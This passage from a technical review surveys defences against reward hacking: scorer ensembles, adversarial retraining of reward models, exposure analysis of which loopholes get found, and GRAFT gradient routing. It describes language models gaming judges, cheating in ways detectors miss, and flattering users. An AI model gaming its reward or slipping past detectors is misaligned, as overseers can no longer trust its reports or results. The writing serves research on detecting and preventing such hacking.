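Using the lowest score protects against any tumble that at least one scorer detects. How many tumbles all three miss depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to tumble and each scorer misses 100 of them. If the errors are independent, all three miss about one tumble (1,000 × 0.1³), and a fourth scorer would probably detect it. But if every scorer misses the same 50 tumbles, for instance because the camera angle hides the robot's legs, adding more scorers doesn't help with those 50. A penalty for disagreement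 has no effect on them either, because the scores agree.

Coste and colleagues tested their ensembles against a larger gold reward model, with a quarter of the training labels reversed to imitate human disagreement. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising variance avoided over-optimisation, but using the plain average did not. Under reinforcement learning, the first two methods reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered final performance.

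*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reported less encouraging results with human preference data. Coste and colleagues' reward models had all started from the same pretrained network. Eisenstein and colleagues also pretrained five networks from scratch so that their reward models would differ more. On a summarising task, they used each kind of reward model to pick the best of many summaries, and a larger reward model compared the picks with the starting policy's summaries. The picks won 90% of the time with separately pretrained reward models, 87.3% with reward models that shared their pretraining, and 85.3% with a single reward model.

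Even the separately pretrained scorers shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot on the scorers' average, about half of its answers became lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became short and vague when it was for factual accuracy. The scorers had been trained on similar examples and made the same errors on answers unlike those examples.

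Later work supports this explanation. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on mathematics using the average judgement of four language models from different developers. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the average score kept rising. The experiment tested only averaging, the least cautious of the three rules. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding scorers removes independent errors, but training still optimises for any bias the scorers share.

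*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites an estimate by Kohli that nine frontier models from seven families provide only about two independent votes. If every pair of judges is equally correlated, that implies a correlation of about 0.44, and even an unlimited number of such judges would provide only 2.3 independent votes. A designer would gain more from a scorer that receives different information than from more such judges. Luo and colleagues' redrawn scenes, which put the other drawers back, worked for a similar reason.

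### Retraining the scorer on its mistakes

A designer can also correct a single scorer as the policy finds its mistakes, instead of adding more scorers. *Cooper* (2025) compared a frozen reward model with one that kept training alongside the policy, on mathematics problems. With the frozen model, accuracy fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120 as the reward jumped to nearly 1. With the updated model, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%.

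Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, look for mistakes before the main training starts. They train an adversary, a language model that earns

r₁ − λr₂

for an answer, where r₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, r₂ is the score from another reward model, and λ is usually above 1. The answer must also score above a threshold on the first model. The adversary found bad answers with high scores for three leading reward models, with a success rate above 80%. Some had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

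Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 comparisons, each pairing one of these answers with a better ordinary one, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the adversary could no longer find successful attacks. With the corrected model, a chatbot could train for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

The correction delayed hacking but didn't make it impossible, possibly because of how the adversary is rewarded. If λ is 2, the adversary gets a reward of 6 for an answer that scores 2 on the first model and −2 on the other, but −2 for an answer that scores 2 on both. The adversary therefore avoids answers that both models overrate, and the corrected model never trains on them. Training harder against the answers the adversary does find may not help much either. In a related experiment, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text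 Scoring Models* (2026) found that stronger adversarial training didn't significantly improve the chatbot's answers any further.

Repeatedly retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers also has limited benefit. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this with labels from a gold reward model. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement levelled off after three rounds and some over-optimisation always remained. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was the most reliable approach, but it limited how much the policy could improve.

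Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, help explain what happens after a correction. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with other language models as judges. For each known kind of bad answer, they calculated its exposure,

(how often the starting policy gives it) × (how often the judge accepts it).

Suppose the policy gives 256 answers per training step. A trick that appears in 2% of answers and works 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step, while one that appears in 1% and works 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times. The first trick has higher exposure, so the policy should exploit it, even though the judge accepts the second more often. In all 12 of the main runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the trick with the highest exposure.

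In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one trick with a fixed rule, as a designer might after discovering it. Each time, the policy exploited a different trick, and in three of the four runs exposure had correctly predicted which one. Lyu and colleagues had deliberately added tricks to the model's earlier training data, and without them the model exploited nothing within 300 steps. The runs therefore show how exploitation moves from one trick to another, but not how often this would happen in ordinary training.

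Retraining also needs a source of correct labels. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and scorer that learn only from each other can settle on shared mistakes. An automatic detector may reduce the number of human labels needed. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained to recognise exploits from a reward model's internal activity. It helped suppress exploits in areas it had not been trained on. But exploitation also spread between areas, as a policy trained to game programming tasks became more likely to flatter users.

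### Confining what the model learns from detected hacks

A designer could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an imperfect detector flags a hack. The detector then becomes part of the reward, so training can favour hacks that it misses. Wong and colleagues compared detectors that made random errors with realistic detectors of similar or higher accuracy, whose errors followed patterns. The detectors with random errors restrained hacking at least as well.

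Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, keep the detector out of the reward. Their method, GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning), adds two sets of parameters to a language model and works as follows:

1. The model answers with both sets switched on and earns the usual reward, even for a hack.
2. If the detector flags an answer, training updates only the "forget" set.
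3. If the detector doesn't flag it, training updates both the "forget" and "retain" sets.
4. After training, the designer deletes the forget set.

The model also trains with the forget set switched off, usually on a separate task that it can't hack, so that it still works once the set is deleted.

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Countdown-Code with an 8-billion-parameter model and a detector that recognised only one of three kinds of cheating. When they penalised detected cheating instead, the model stopped using the kind the detector recognised but still cheated undetected in about 26% of answers. With GRAFT, the model cheated in up to 38% of answers during training, but almost never after the deletion. It also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training, roughly as many as with the best alternative method.

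This result is limited evidence about undetected hacks, because during training with GRAFT the model hardly ever tried the kinds of cheating that the detector missed, probably because the detected kind already earned full reward. Six simpler tasks provide a better test, because in some of them a much smaller model kept producing undetected hacks throughout training. GRAFT left less hacking than any other method tested on these tasks, but Ward and colleagues combined it with some training under a penalty.

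The researchers also tried GRAFT on a 32-billion-parameter model that learned by imitating recorded programming sessions instead of by reinforcement. Half of the sessions contained hacks, and the detector labelled a fifth of those. When later told to hack, the model trained with GRAFT hacked in none of 99 tasks, while a model trained only on honest sessions hacked in about 30%. Without that instruction, most methods led to little hacking, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. The researchers did only one training run per method.

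GRAFT can fail if the model learns to do nothing but hack, because it then produces no honest answers to learn from. Useful skills can also end up in the forget set and disappear with it. If undetected hacks have little in common with detected ones, the retain set may learn them. The reinforcement-learning tests used simple rules as detectors, models of at most 8 billion parameters and tasks with a single answer. It is therefore unclear how GRAFT would perform with a language model as the detector or with an agent that takes many steps.

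A designer may start without any labelled hacks. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a variant that uses artificial examples to prepare the removable parameters. This variant suppressed about 63% of hacking, while methods with labels suppressed nearly all of it.

### Would these defences protect a multiplied reward?

A robot can exploit a multiplied reward by using a posture that the scorer misreads, by making return trips without a penalty, or by crossing a hazard where it receives no reward but isn't penalized. None of the experiments above tested these three exploits, so the entries in the table are inferences.

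| Defence | Misread posture | Free return trips | Crossing a hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early stopping | Prevents a fall in true reward if the angle is right | Same | Same |
| χ² penalty on states visited | Works if the starting policy rarely uses the posture | Works if the starting policy rarely makes them | Needs a strong penalty if visits are brief |
| KL penalty on actions | Discourages it if it needs unusual actions | Same | Same |
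| Lowest of several scores | Works if one scorer recognises it | No effect | No effect |
| Retrained scorer | Works once the posture has correct labels | No effect | No effect |
| GRAFT | Works if lessons from flagged postures carry over | Possible with a suitable detector | Possible with a suitable detector |

Better scores can't prevent the return trips or the crossing, because both earn reward even with a perfect scorer. VARL's success with a retrained discriminator is therefore encouraging only for reward hacking caused by scoring errors.

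Penalizing a policy for visiting different states from the starting policy could prevent the return trips. In the corridor example, ten laps earn an average of 0.5 per step over a 200-step episode, while a single crossing earns 0.05. If the robot is upside down half the time when it runs laps, but only 1% of the time under an acceptable starting policy, the square root of the χ² divergence between the two is about 4.9. Subtracting a tenth of this from the average reward makes laps score lower than a single crossing, assuming that the robot that crosses once stays close to the starting policy.

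The hazard is harder because the robot spends only 5 of its 200 steps there. If the starting policy spends 1% of its time in the hazard, the share rises only to 2.5%, and the penalty has to be about ten times as strong to outweigh the 30 extra units of progress. Such a strong penalty could also prevent useful changes. A much weaker one would be enough if the starting policy almost never entered the hazard.

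With GRAFT, the scorer could flag every episode that contains a disapproved step, which would confine what the robot learns from laps and crossings to the forget set. But an untrained robot tumbles in most episodes, so the retain set would have very little to learn from at first. Ending each episode at the first disapproved step has the same drawback, though it needs no extra parameters. Early stopping has a different problem with FoG. Its guarantee depends on a fixed proxy reward, but METRA's map, and therefore the reward, keeps changing during training.
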